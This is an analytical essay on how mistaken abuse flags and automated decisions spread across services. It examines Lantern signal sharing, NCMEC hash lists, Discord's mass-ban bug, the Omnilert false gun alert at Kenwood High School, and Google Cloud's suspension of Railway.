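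Members reported acting on at least 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, in addition to any action the uploaders had already taken. (Another page of the same report gives 31,485.) The true number may be higher because reporting is voluntary. The reported number is more than four times the number of account details shared that year, partly because one web address can lead to many accounts. During Lantern's pilot, the file-hosting company MEGA gave Meta web addresses of confirmed abuse material. Meta investigated and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023*.

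Such a large removal depends on how well investigators separate people who trade abuse material from people who post a link for other reasons. The Facebook study of 150 reported accounts found that many users share abuse images without malicious intent.

### What Lantern can find

The Tech Coalition's main argument for Lantern is that offenders use several services, so no single company sees everything they do. An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a private messaging app and demand money through a payment service. The game company may see only a friendly chat, and the payment company may see only a small transfer.

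One investigation began when police asked Meta about a man who was sharing abuse material. Meta found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, and signs of a network that included a mother and a babysitter. It reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern.

Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them. Microsoft also acted against several Xbox accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to multiple arrests.

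Block could hardly have found these accounts alone, because a payment for abuse material can look like any other payment. But the Tech Coalition chose which cases to publish, and it hasn't disclosed how many of the 18 account holders the police arrested or cleared. The case is good evidence that Lantern can expose a network, but not of how often its signals lead to an innocent person.

### Checking before acting

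Lantern doesn't ban anybody itself. Its rules require members to review signals by hand before uploading them, and recipients may act only if they find a breach of their own policies. If every company followed these rules well, a false accusation on one service usually wouldn't lead to action on another, because the second company would find nothing wrong.

MEGA followed this procedure in a case from Brazil. Meta had shared a link to a MEGA folder, and MEGA's staff opened it, confirmed that it contained abuse material and disabled it. They then closed four associated accounts.

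Uploaders may not always look at a page before sharing its address. Most of the web addresses that members uploaded in 2024 had only a general tag for abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies may have found the addresses in advertisements or discussions and uploaded them without opening the pages. A recipient who assumes that somebody has looked at the page could be mistaken.

Recipients can't review every signal either. Reviewing the signals shared in 2025 at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and every member would have to do the same. In practice, a company has to use software to find matches and then review only those.

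The software can also take over the second step. In 2025, five companies connected their systems to Lantern through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data, and 22 used it through a web page. The other four didn't have access yet. The Tech Coalition wants more members to use the API because it makes matching faster. A company using the API could write a program that bans every matched account, although Lantern's rules forbid this.

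The Tech Coalition hired the consultancy BSR to look for such problems before the launch. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) found that most participants checked signals by hand, but warned that others might act on them automatically. BSR expected the rule on manual review to be hard to enforce, particularly at small companies with few moderators.

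Even a few careless members can cause most of the harm. Suppose a company wrongly lists the email address of an innocent woman who has accounts with ten other members. If all ten check properly and each has a 5% chance of wrongly banning her, she loses half an account on average. If two of the ten ban every match, she loses

$$2 + 8 \times 0.05 = 2.4$$

accounts on average, nearly five times as many.

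The effect of requiring a company to find a breach of its own rules also depends on what those rules prohibit. A company might reasonably ban anyone who has exploited a child anywhere from its service, but then a signal from another company could be the only evidence of a breach. BSR warned that some participants might punish users for conduct on other platforms without verifying it.

The Tech Coalition requires members to complete training and a compliance review every year. One company failed to meet the requirements in 2024 and had to leave. In 2025, 30 of the 31 members passed, and the other had joined too late in the year to take part. But the 2024 process relied on training, a survey and a data protection assessment that members completed themselves. These might not reveal a moderator who approves every match without looking at it.

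### Pressure to act automatically

BSR also warned that the law could push companies into acting on signals automatically. Lantern is voluntary, and companies don't have to act on a signal. But if a country requires companies to look for child abuse material and remove it, a company may worry that ignoring a signal would break the law.

Suppose a company investigates a signal, finds nothing and leaves the account open. If the user later abuses a child, the signal proves that the company had a warning. If the company instead bans an innocent user, it loses one customer and probably hears no more about it. Like Takáts's banks, the company has a reason to act even on little evidence.

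BSR thought the same fear might instead keep companies from using Lantern at all, because a company can't ignore a signal it never receives. Its warning was a prediction from 2023, when only ten companies were taking part. The Tech Coalition hasn't reported any automatic bans, but it also hasn't published a test that would detect them.

Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, automates its response to outside reports of phishing and to most copyright reports, according to its *H2 2025 transparency report*. In the second half of 2025 it received 258,592 reports of phishing, in which criminals imitate a trustworthy website to steal passwords. Cloudflare is enrolled in Lantern but wasn't yet contributing regularly that year.

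Cloudflare received only 840 appeals over phishing in those six months. It may have made few mistakes, or few website owners may have noticed or known how to appeal. It received 182 reports of child sexual abuse material in the same period, few enough for a person to examine each one.

Automation is easier to defend for phishing than for child exploitation. A fake banking page can steal passwords within minutes, and the owner of a wrongly blocked site can show what was on it. A person accused of exploiting children may have much more to lose, and if the signal contains only an email address, they may have no content to show in their defense.

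### Sending a signal to fewer companies

Since 2024, Lantern members have been able to share a signal with selected partners instead of everyone, which can also limit the damage. In the earlier calculation of how flags spread, halving the number of recipients would halve R.

In one pilot, a platform noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts and telling other users to contact them under usernames on a second platform. It sent the confirmed usernames directly to the second platform, which investigated them and took action on 73.5%. Targeted sharing can still be useful, at least when the sender knows which company needs the information.

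Some of the remaining 26.5% of usernames may no longer have existed, and others may have belonged to offenders who had left no evidence on the second platform, so this share shouldn't be read as false positives. The precision of the shared usernames isn't 73.5% either, both for this reason and because the second platform could have banned innocent people.

The Tech Coalition now allows restricted sharing of information about children who may have abused other children. When BSR wrote its assessment, members could not share any information about children except hashes of abuse material. BSR advised keeping that ban unless evidence showed that more sharing was necessary. By 2025, companies were detecting more abuse by minors, and the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for sharing those minors' details. The uploader must take extra care to verify the information, mark it as sensitive and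 send it only to the company directly involved.

Banks and payment companies in Lantern receive signals but can't upload any. In the pilot that first admitted them, they used a separate database, and technology companies shared a signal with them only after confirming that the case involved money. A payment company that wrongly closes an account therefore can't send its mistake back into Lantern, but it can still report the customer to the authorities. BSR considered this risk in a later review and stressed that people need financial services to exercise many of their other rights.

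### When two companies agree

Members sometimes treat a matching signal as confirmation that an earlier decision was right. In another Brazilian case, Meta shared signals about a 17-year-old who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing abuse material. Some of the signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. According to the Tech Coalition, the matches made both companies more confident in those removals.

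Treating a match between two companies' flags as added confirmation is reasonable if each company saw different evidence, but if one company acted on the other's flag, this counts the same flag twice.

A Lantern member can attach the number of its CyberTipline report to a signal, which lets recipients recognise two signals that come from the same report. This works only if uploaders add the number, and it can't reveal that two separate reports rely on the same mistaken classifier.

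ThreatExchange, the Meta system that hosts Lantern, can also hide disagreement. It stores an item, such as a hash, separately from each member's opinion of it. For companies that want a quick answer, it offers a status field that shows the most severe opinion, according to */&lt;privacy-group&gt;/threat_updates*, a page in Meta's developer manual. If one company calls an item malicious and three call it harmless, the field shows "malicious".

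A recipient can look up each opinion and who gave it, which would reveal the other three. But a program that reads only the status would act on a single accusation, no matter how many companies had rejected it. Using the most severe opinion makes sense for choosing what to review first, since someone should look at anything that one member considers dangerous, but it is a bad basis for a ban.

### Deleting a signal

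Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. This prevents members from deleting each other's evidence, but a company that finds another member's mistake can't correct it. It can give feedback on the signal and hope the uploader responds.

Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. Companies delete signals that were wrong, but also signals that have reached the end of their permitted storage time, and the Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many were deleted for each reason.

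The Tech Coalition probably can't tell at present how often its members accuse someone wrongly, because after deleting a signal it keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects the privacy of people who shouldn't have been on the list, but the coalition could also record whether the signal had expired or was mistaken without keeping anything about the person.

Whether recipients learn of a deletion depends on how they get their data. One ThreatExchange feed sends updates within seconds, including notices of deleted items. Meta tells recipients to remove those items from their own copies because somebody may have shared them in error.

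The notices expire after 90 days according to the manual page on the feed, but after 30 according to Meta's *Best Practices for Using ThreatExchange*. A company that doesn't check the feed in time will miss the notice and may keep the deleted signal indefinitely.

The same guide describes this feed as the only API that reports deletions. Companies that use another route must periodically download everything again to find out what has been deleted. Meta doesn't offer the feed to every group on ThreatExchange, and neither Meta nor the Tech Coalition has said publicly whether Lantern has it. Even if it does, at most five members could have received its notices in 2025, because only five used the API. The Tech Coalition hasn't said whether the web page alerts the other 22 when a signal is deleted.

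Deletion can also be incomplete. Meta's *Delete Data* notes that the underlying item may still exist after a company deletes its opinion of it. This is useful if another company has its own evidence against the item. But if the other company only copied the first one's opinion, the accusation remains after the first company has withdrawn it.

### Appealing a ban

Every Lantern member must let its users appeal, and must act on justified appeals within a normal time for the industry. Members hear their own appeals because they make their own decisions. BSR pointed out that someone banned by several companies because of one false signal must therefore appeal to each company separately.

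Suppose three companies, A, B and C, ban an innocent man because of a signal from A.

1. He appeals to B and wins. B restores his account, but it can't delete A's signal, and C doesn't have to follow B's decision.
2. He appeals to A and wins. Lantern's rules require A to have a way of removing signals that no longer apply and to inform the Tech Coalition.
3. C may receive a notice telling it to delete its copy of the signal. The Tech Coalition's published rules don't mention any duty to reopen the ban.
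4. He has to appeal to C as well, and C may not know that A has changed its mind.

He also has to realise that the bans are connected. BSR warned that companies might punish users without notice for something that happened on another platform. If C tells him only that he broke its child safety rules, he will look for something he did on C's service and won't find it.

Companies have some reason to be vague, because an offender who learns which account gave him away can abandon it and warn others. But they could tell each other about successful appeals without telling the user where the signal came from. If A knew which members had downloaded the signal and informed them all, C could review the man's case before he appealed.

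### Counting the mistakes

In 2023, BSR recommended that the Tech Coalition publish how many signals were unsubstantiated and how many accounts members had wrongly removed. The 2025 report contains neither number. If 1% of the 31,504 actions against accounts were mistakes, about 315 accounts would be affected, and at 10% about 3,150 would be.

BSR acknowledged that openness could help offenders learn how to manipulate the system, and that companies that admit mistakes could face lawsuits and leave. These are good reasons not to publish details of individual signals, but much weaker reasons to withhold one overall error rate, from which an offender would learn almost nothing.

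An average would still hide differences between groups. BSR expected false accusations to be more common against LGBT people, because of old prejudices that link them to child abuse, and against sex workers, who share more sexual content. It also expected more errors in languages for which companies have fewer moderators and weaker software. BSR mentioned the removal of nude photographs that families share for medical reasons, which had happened to Mark.

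The Tech Coalition plans to collect results throughout the year instead of relying on an annual survey. It also wants to count how often signals match accounts that the recipient had already banned. This count would help show which signals are useful, but it can't measure false positives, because an earlier ban may have been wrong too. Measuring false positives would require someone to re-examine a sample of the bans.

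### NCMEC's fingerprint list

NCMEC's list of known abuse images has a stricter entry rule. Its analysts look at an image or video at least three times to confirm that it shows child sexual abuse before adding its hash. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

| | Lantern | NCMEC's list |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Hashes, web addresses, keywords and account details | Hashes of images and videos |
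| Who checks an entry first | The company that uploads it | NCMEC's analysts, at least three times |
| Number of companies at the end of 2025 | 31 | 78 |

If three reviewers each wrongly approved 5% of innocent images, and did so independently, all three would approve one innocent image in 8,000. If the same images misled all three, they would all approve one in 20.

Analysts are likely to share some mistakes. If one misjudges a picture because they are tired, the next may still judge it correctly. But three analysts who see a parent's photograph of a child's infection without the messages to the doctor all lack the same information. In Lantern, a recipient company may at least have other evidence about the user, such as their conversations.

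A hash is also narrower than an email address because it identifies one file rather than a person. A false entry therefore affects only people who have that file or one that looks like it. That may be a single household for a private family photograph, but it could be thousands of people for a widely shared picture of an adult.

The three reviews don't cover everything companies receive through NCMEC. NCMEC also hosts several other sharing schemes, including some in which companies exchange hashes of suspected material. NCMEC had labelled one of William Lawshe's images "unconfirmed", but Verizon's contractor still reported it automatically.

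Companies also add hashes of new images to the shared lists. Google may create a hash when it finds new abuse material, and it shares hashes with NCMEC so that other companies can use them, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. NCMEC's reviews are therefore an important safeguard against one company's mistake spreading to 78 other companies, but NCMEC's annual report doesn't give the number of hashes it later had to withdraw.

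Investigators also get the list through Cellebrite, which makes software for examining seized phones and computers and has built NCMEC's hashes into one of its tools. Forensic Magazine's *Using the NCMEC Hash Value List*, an article promoting the tool, says an examiner can match known files instantly and black them out so that nobody has to view them.

This spares examiners much distress and lets them concentrate on new images. But if a listed picture were innocent, the examiner might never see it. The police cleared Mark because an investigator looked at the evidence, so it would be sensible for somebody to view at least the files on which a charge depends.

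## Corrections that never arrived at Discord and in a Baltimore County school

Many of the false positives described so far spread because nobody with the right evidence checked them in time. At Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, people did check and correctly rejected the flags. Discord still kept thousands of innocent users banned, and police handcuffed a teenager over a bag of crisps.

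### How a pause became a ban

Discord's software flags uploaded images that resemble known harmful material. To allow for accidental matches, a flag was supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the image. The company had already been moving towards limited penalties of this kind, according to Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users*. John Redgrave, its vice president of trust and safety, said the industry had plenty of blunt tools and needed more precise ones.

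From May 2026, a bug turned the pause into a ban. The forum user donn (2026), in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, reproduced Discord's public explanation, which describes these two sequences:

| Stage | What Discord intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags an image | It pauses the user's uploads | It banned the account |
| An employee reviews the image | The user keeps the account but can't upload | The user had already lost the account |
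| The employee clears the image | The software ends the pause | The ban stayed in place |
| Afterwards | The user carries on as before | The user stayed banned until Discord discovered the bug |

According to Discord, a ban over a screenshot from the game Minecraft came before anyone had reviewed the image, and the reviewers then cleared it. A writer for Windows Central found it hard to imagine that somebody had looked at the screenshot and decided it deserved a ban.

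Discord's employees withdrew the flag but relied on software to lift the ban. The bug that had imposed the ban also stopped the software from lifting it. An employee who had just cleared an image probably had no reason to check the account again.

### Two months without anyone noticing

The bug banned more than 8,000 accounts, but Discord's published totals differ slightly. Discord said publicly that it banned about 8,200 accounts from May until the last week before the announcement and 200 more over the following weekend, for a total of about 8,400. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave a total of about 8,200, with about 200 over the weekend and about 8,000 before that. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes both statements. Vishnevskiy may have rounded 8,200 down to 8,000, or one statement may have confused the total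 with the earlier bans.

Vishnevskiy also said that only the 200 weekend bans involved images with grids, and that the other bans involved other harmless images. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) traces the controversy to a post on X by the user tallcowyt, who warned that any picture of a square grid could lead to a permanent ban. Users reported bans over chessboards, Minecraft inventories and game textures, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also lists spreadsheets. Discord acknowledged the mistake on 7 July.

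The 200 bans that weekend, about 100 a day, were not unusually many. If the bug appeared at the very beginning of May, it banned nearly 130 accounts a day on average until the start of July, and if it appeared later, the average was higher. That weekend probably stood out because users could now see what their bans had in common. Someone banned over an ordinary holiday photo could not have known that thousands of others were in the same position.

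Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug hit roughly one in 24,000. A rise that small could easily go unnoticed in a chart of total bans. But Discord could have searched for accounts that its employees had cleared and that were still banned for the same image, since there should never have been any. Even a small random sample would probably have been enough. If only one in ten cleared accounts had stayed banned, Discord would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one by checking 20.

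Such a check has to run separately from the software that lifts bans, or the same bug could break both. Discord could also have made every restriction expire after a few days unless an employee confirmed the match. That would have limited the harm from a lost correction, but offenders could have uploaded again whenever reviewers fell behind, and this bug might have disabled the expiry too.

Discord says it fixed the bug and unbanned everyone affected. It also says it is working on better safeguards, but it didn't describe them in its announcement. It asked anyone with remaining problems to reply to its post. Users of X attached a note to that post disputing that everyone had their account back. Neither claim is easy to check from outside, because a user who is still banned may have been banned for another reason. Some Meta users also stayed banned after a successful appeal, but Discord has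 at least explained how this happened to its own users.

It is unknown whether Discord reported any of these users to the authorities. In its explanation, Discord didn't mention reports or specify that the "known harmful material" was child sexual abuse imagery, although donn and others assumed it was. Discord did say that an employee always reviews flagged content before the company takes any action. If that held for reports, reviewers would have prevented false ones. But the bug had already led to bans without this review, so the statement isn't much reassurance. Unbanning a user also wouldn't withdraw a report Discord had already sent.

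### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use software by Omnilert, a Virginia company, to look for guns in images from thousands of security cameras. When the software flags something, Omnilert's staff review the image. If they think it shows a gun, they forward it to the school system, whose safety team either cancels the alert or validates it and calls the police.

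On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The software flagged him, and Omnilert's staff confirmed the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

| Time | Event | Part of the official alert process? |
|---|---|---|
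| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert | Yes |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it | Yes |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | No |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives | No |

The police were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers ordering several people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching Allen. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that officers had pointed their guns at him. The officers found the empty crisp packet.

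Nobody seems to dispute the order of events. A police statement quoted by ArcaMax and the lawsuit that Allen and three of his friends filed in November 2026 both put the cancellation before the principal's message. The disagreement is mainly about who should have prevented the police response.

### Where the cancellation stopped

According to early reports, the principal didn't know that the safety team had cancelled the alert. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and found that the principal had overlooked a text message about the cancellation, The Banner reported.

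The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspectors thought someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss a new message. The principal also rightly tried to contact the safety staff, but nobody answered. An answer would have settled the matter. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had said the school grounds were clear.

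So the correction initially travelled by the same route as the error. But once the principal contacted the school's police officer, the alert passed from person to person outside Omnilert's system, where the cancellation couldn't reach.

According to *Omnilert*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the complaint alleges that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of the original alert, and that the officer forwarded it to the county police. If so, this could explain how the correction got lost. A screenshot taken before the cancellation doesn't change to "cancelled" as an alert on a live page can, so anyone who receives it has to check separately whether the alert is still valid.

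A phone call has the same weakness. "A suspicious person with a weapon" leaves out the source of the report and the fact that three people had already rejected it. One of those three worked for the police department that sent the officers. The inspectors found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police, so the department probably had the information it needed. To use it, the department would have had to connect a precinct's call about an armed person with an alert that some of its staff had seen on their phones.

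A similar shortcut caused trouble in another Maryland school emergency. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, found in its review that staff had told the school's police officer directly instead of calling 911. As a result, the first dispatch was incomplete.

Meanwhile, the safety team had no sign that anything was wrong, because it had cancelled the alert and nothing further happened in Omnilert's system. To find out that the cancellation hadn't worked, someone would have had to ask the principal or the police.

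### "Working as intended"

Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told The Banner that the lighting, the colour of the packet and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun, and that it would still look like one to most people. The company had forwarded the image and a short video within seconds and left the decision to the school system, which resolved the alert "within moments".

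Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Several police officers thought so too when they examined it at the scene, but by then they knew he had no gun. The safety team's decision is better evidence against Mitchell's claim, because the team rejected the image within two minutes and without searching anybody. The inspectors disagreed with both Mitchell and Allen about the cause, saying the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the packet.

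Myriam Rogers, the school superintendent, argued that the program is supposed to send a signal for people to review, which fairly describes the first two minutes. But human review is meant to keep the police from responding to false alarms, and in this case it didn't.

Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to law enforcement. A principal who forwarded every alert without checking would almost always call the police unnecessarily.

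*Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that the system gave a 90% probability that there was a gun in the Kenwood alert. That number looks odd, because about 900 of 1,000 alerts with that probability should show a gun, but fewer than 10 in 1,000 alerts needed the police. The comparison isn't exact, since the Kenwood alert may have had an unusually high score, and some alerts may have shown real guns that were no threat, such as a police officer's.

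A less sensitive detector might miss more guns. An Omnilert system had already failed to detect the weapon used in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville.

The inspectors concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it doesn't consider a person's race or gender. But a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without being told who belongs to it, for example if it works less well on images of darker skin. Checking for this would require comparing error rates between groups across many alerts. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which nobody could find out by testing the software.

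The lawsuit accuses Omnilert of negligence and the police of an unlawful search. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held...* (Eberhart, 2026) describes it as a test of whether the makers of such software are legally responsible for its false alarms. Omnilert can point out that its customer caught the mistake, but the plaintiffs can reply that Omnilert's reviewers should have caught it before the principal received an alert.

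### Getting a cancellation to the police

The school system says principals receive alerts only "for awareness" and should contact the safety team if they have concerns. Its spokeswoman first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, but corrected this later that week. If the rule wasn't clear to the spokeswoman, it may not have been clear to the principals either. Following it would also be hard for a principal who has just received a message about a gun at their school.

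Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends its alerts only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, said that principals aren't security experts and that limiting recipients prevents miscommunication. Baltimore County's spokeswoman noted that its school system is much larger.

To illustrate Stoddard's argument, suppose that three of the 15 people who received the Kenwood alert cancelled it, and that each of the other 12 had a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation. The chance that at least one of them would miss it is 46%. If only two other people had received the alert, the chance would be about 10%. But with fewer recipients, fewer people could step in if the safety team failed to respond to a real gun.

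Baltimore County mostly responded with training. By late November 2025, it had retrained administrators and its police partners and reminded school police officers what to do after hours. The training may help, but the inspectors couldn't confirm that the original training had happened, because the school system had no attendance records. They recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. They also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app might have helped the principal, but it wouldn't update a screenshot on a police officer's phone.

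The plaintiffs' lawyers propose sending cancellations automatically to the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. They have asked the court to ban Omnilert's detector and similar systems from the county's schools until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

Dispatchers could send officers immediately and check the alert while the officers are on their way. If they checked first, people could die when the alert is real and the safety team doesn't answer. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's message, and the safety team had needed only two minutes to recognise the mistake.

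## The cloud suspension that took down Railway

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage, wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other firms' software. Google restored Railway's access within minutes, at 22:29 UTC, but the outage lasted until about 06:14 the next morning. The quick correction made little difference here, whereas Discord's bans and the Kenwood alert did harm because a correction got lost.

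Railway runs developers' code so that they don't have to manage servers. It has more than three million users, who host about ten million services and databases there, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). All of these users depended on Railway's account at Google, including those whose software ran on other companies' machines.

### How a visitor reaches a website on Railway

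Railway uses its own machines, which it calls Metal, and rents others from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. When somebody visits a customer's website, the request first reaches one of Railway's edge proxies, servers that pass requests on to the right machine. The proxy finds that machine in a routing table, a list of where each customer's software is running.

The routing table changes whenever Railway starts or moves a customer's software. The control plane, which manages the rest of Railway's system, keeps the table up to date and runs the dashboard where customers manage their software. Each proxy keeps a temporary copy of the table, called a cache, so it doesn't have to contact the control plane for every visit. When the copy expires, the proxy needs a new one.

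Railway's control plane ran in Google Cloud. A website hosted on Amazon's machines therefore also depended on Google, but only when a proxy had to renew its copy of data from the control plane.

### The timeline

Railway's engineers published a detailed chronology, by Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*. These are the main events, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
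| 22:19 | Railway identifies the suspension as the cause |
| 22:20 | Google suspends the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but Railway's machines there remain off |
| 22:35 | Cached routes begin to expire, and software on Amazon's and Railway's own machines becomes unreachable |
| 23:54 | All of Railway's disks at Google are ready again |
| 01:38 | The network works again |
| 02:47 | GitHub, which stores customers' code, begins to limit Railway's requests |
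| 04:00 | The dashboard and logins work |
| 06:14 | Railway moves from repairs to monitoring |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

According to these times, Railway identified the suspension as the cause a minute before it took effect. Google may have begun shutting off services before the suspension's official start, or one of the times may be wrong. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) reports that Railway noticed a problem even earlier, at around 22:00. The suspension lasted nine minutes by Railway's official time, but at least 19 minutes if it caused the failures at 22:10.

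### A buffer that ran out

For about 15 minutes, the caches kept websites on Amazon's and Railway's own machines reachable. Then the proxies no longer had the routes for sending visitors to them. They returned a 404 error, the usual message for a page that doesn't exist, even though the websites' software was still running.

A bank's buffer is an amount of money, while a cache is a buffer measured in time. It prevents an outage only if

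$$T_{\text{cache}} > T_{\text{reversal}} + T_{\text{restart}},$$

where the three terms are how long the cache lasts, how long it takes to reverse the mistaken decision, and how long it then takes to restart whatever the decision stopped. At Railway, the reversal took nine minutes, so the caches outlasted the suspension itself. But the network took another three hours and nine minutes to come back.

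Khanduri and De Arkland also write that the network kept operating for an hour before the cache expired. Perhaps the first routes expired after 15 minutes and the last after an hour. Either way, the caches would have needed to last more than three hours.

The drawback of keeping routes for longer is that after Railway moves a customer's software, a proxy with an old route keeps sending visitors to the previous machine, which may by then be running something else. Proxies could renew routes often while the control plane is working, and keep using the last known ones when it isn't. Customers couldn't deploy new software during the outage, so most of the old routes to Amazon's and Railway's own machines would probably have stayed correct.

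Expiry is an advantage for copies of flags. If Lantern's members had to discard each signal unless its uploader renewed it, even a company that had missed a deletion notice would eventually discard the deleted signal.

### Three suppliers that depended on one account

To make its control plane hard to break, Railway ran copies in several of Google's zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail separately, and tested losing several machines and components at once. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but all the copies belonged to the account that Google suspended, so they stopped together in a common failure. The websites on Amazon's machines then became unreachable because the control plane had stopped, which was contagion.

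Adding suppliers doesn't help much if the routes to all of them come from the same one. Suppose each of the three suppliers is unavailable for nine hours a year, at random times. Software that ran on all three and needed only one would almost never go offline. But if the routes to all three come from Google, the software goes offline whenever Google does, for nine hours a year. If a customer uses only Amazon's machines, the total is about 18 hours, because a failure at either Amazon or Google takes the software offline. These figures ignore the caches, which would cover short failures.

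Railway moved its customers' software to its own machines in March 2025 but kept its database and API at Google. It considered this "well within our risk model", according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning* (2026). At the start of 2026, it began renting machines from Amazon and Google again to meet growing demand.

In *We designed the network control plane to survive AZ failures without interruption*, Railway's founder, Jake Cooper (2026), admitted that losing every zone of one cloud "was not in our threat model". A test that blocked the control plane's access to Google Cloud until the caches expired would probably have revealed the problem.

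### Restoring access without restoring service

When Google lifted the suspension, Railway regained access to its account, but its machines were still off and it couldn't read its disks. The disks, networking and machines needed separate repairs. The disks were ready by 23:54, but Railway then had to wait for Google's network. When Khanduri and De Arkland wrote their report, Google had not yet confirmed whether it had caused the delay.

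Google reversed its decision nine minutes after the official time of the suspension, but another 7 hours and 45 minutes or so passed before 06:14. Halving those nine minutes would have saved less than five minutes if the rest of the recovery had taken just as long. A five-minute check before the suspension could have prevented the whole outage. It would also have given any real offenders five more minutes, but that matters much less in most cases of misused computing power than when a child is in danger.

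Some effects lasted even longer. Railway lost its records of which users had accepted its terms of service, so it had to ask them again. A customer commenting in aarondf's forum thread *Incident Report* wrote that their service had been down for more than 11 hours. They said they had to redeploy it by hand, although Railway had declared the incident resolved. This is only one customer's account, but programs can stay down after the platform they run on has recovered.

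Smaller companies may also wait longer for the reversal itself. In agwa.name's *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again*, the operator of SSLMate, a service for managing websites' security certificates, says Google emailed him several times that his projects had been "reinstated", but he still couldn't open its control panel. Everything began working only after another email seven hours later, at least 19 hours after the suspension. Railway could file a top-priority request and contact its own account manager, although one of its engineers told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage.

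### How the recovery set off GitHub's limits

Railway's customers can log in through GitHub, which also notifies Railway when they change their code. GitHub limits how many requests another company can send it in a given period, which stops a faulty or malicious program from overwhelming it.

The outage had emptied Railway's caches, so Railway had to ask GitHub again for information it would normally have stored. Its systems were also retrying requests that had failed during the outage. GitHub began to reject some of this traffic at 02:47, more than an hour after the network had recovered. Some users couldn't log in, and Railway couldn't build new versions of their software.

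Retries can make such a surge grow. Suppose Railway handles 1,000 logins a minute and normally answers 900 of them from a cache. GitHub receives the other 100, well below its limit of 500 a minute. If the cache is empty, GitHub receives all 1,000 requests and rejects 500. If those 500 users try again a minute later, along with 1,000 new users, GitHub receives 1,500 requests and rejects 1,000. The number of requests keeps rising until the cache has refilled or people give up, even though the original fault is gone.

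GitHub's limit probably worked as designed, because a burst of retries from a recovering company can look much like an attack. But Google's attempt to stop abuse had triggered a second protective system, this one at GitHub, which had received no flag about Railway.

Railway slowed down its own queue by pausing new deployments and then releasing them gradually, so that they wouldn't all start at once. A company can also slow its requests to suppliers by waiting longer after each rejection and adding a random delay, which keeps thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment. This makes some users wait longer but wastes fewer requests.

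### Whether a classifier was involved

Khanduri and De Arkland describe the suspension as part of an automated action that affected many accounts. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. TechRadar later reported, without naming a source, that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, which uses a lot of computing power to earn digital money.

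TechRadar also reported that Google had warned the affected users, but Railway says Google didn't contact individual customers beforehand. Google may have warned only some of them, or its warning may have gone to an address nobody at Railway was checking.

A company like Railway could be hard for abuse detection to judge because it runs strangers' software, and a few cryptocurrency miners among its users might make the whole account look suspicious. Angelo Saraceno, an engineer at Railway, suggested to Sharwood that the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule, but InfoQ states that nothing Railway did caused the suspension. Nobody outside Google can tell which is right without its records.

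It is therefore unknown whether a classifier flagged Railway. An "automated action" could also follow a fixed rule, or be a script that somebody ran on the wrong list of accounts. In 2024, according to The Stack, Google Cloud deleted the systems of the Australian pension fund UniSuper because Google staff had left a setting blank, not because of a classifier. The Railway outage is good evidence of how the effects of a wrongful suspension spread, but not of how often Google's abuse detection makes mistakes.

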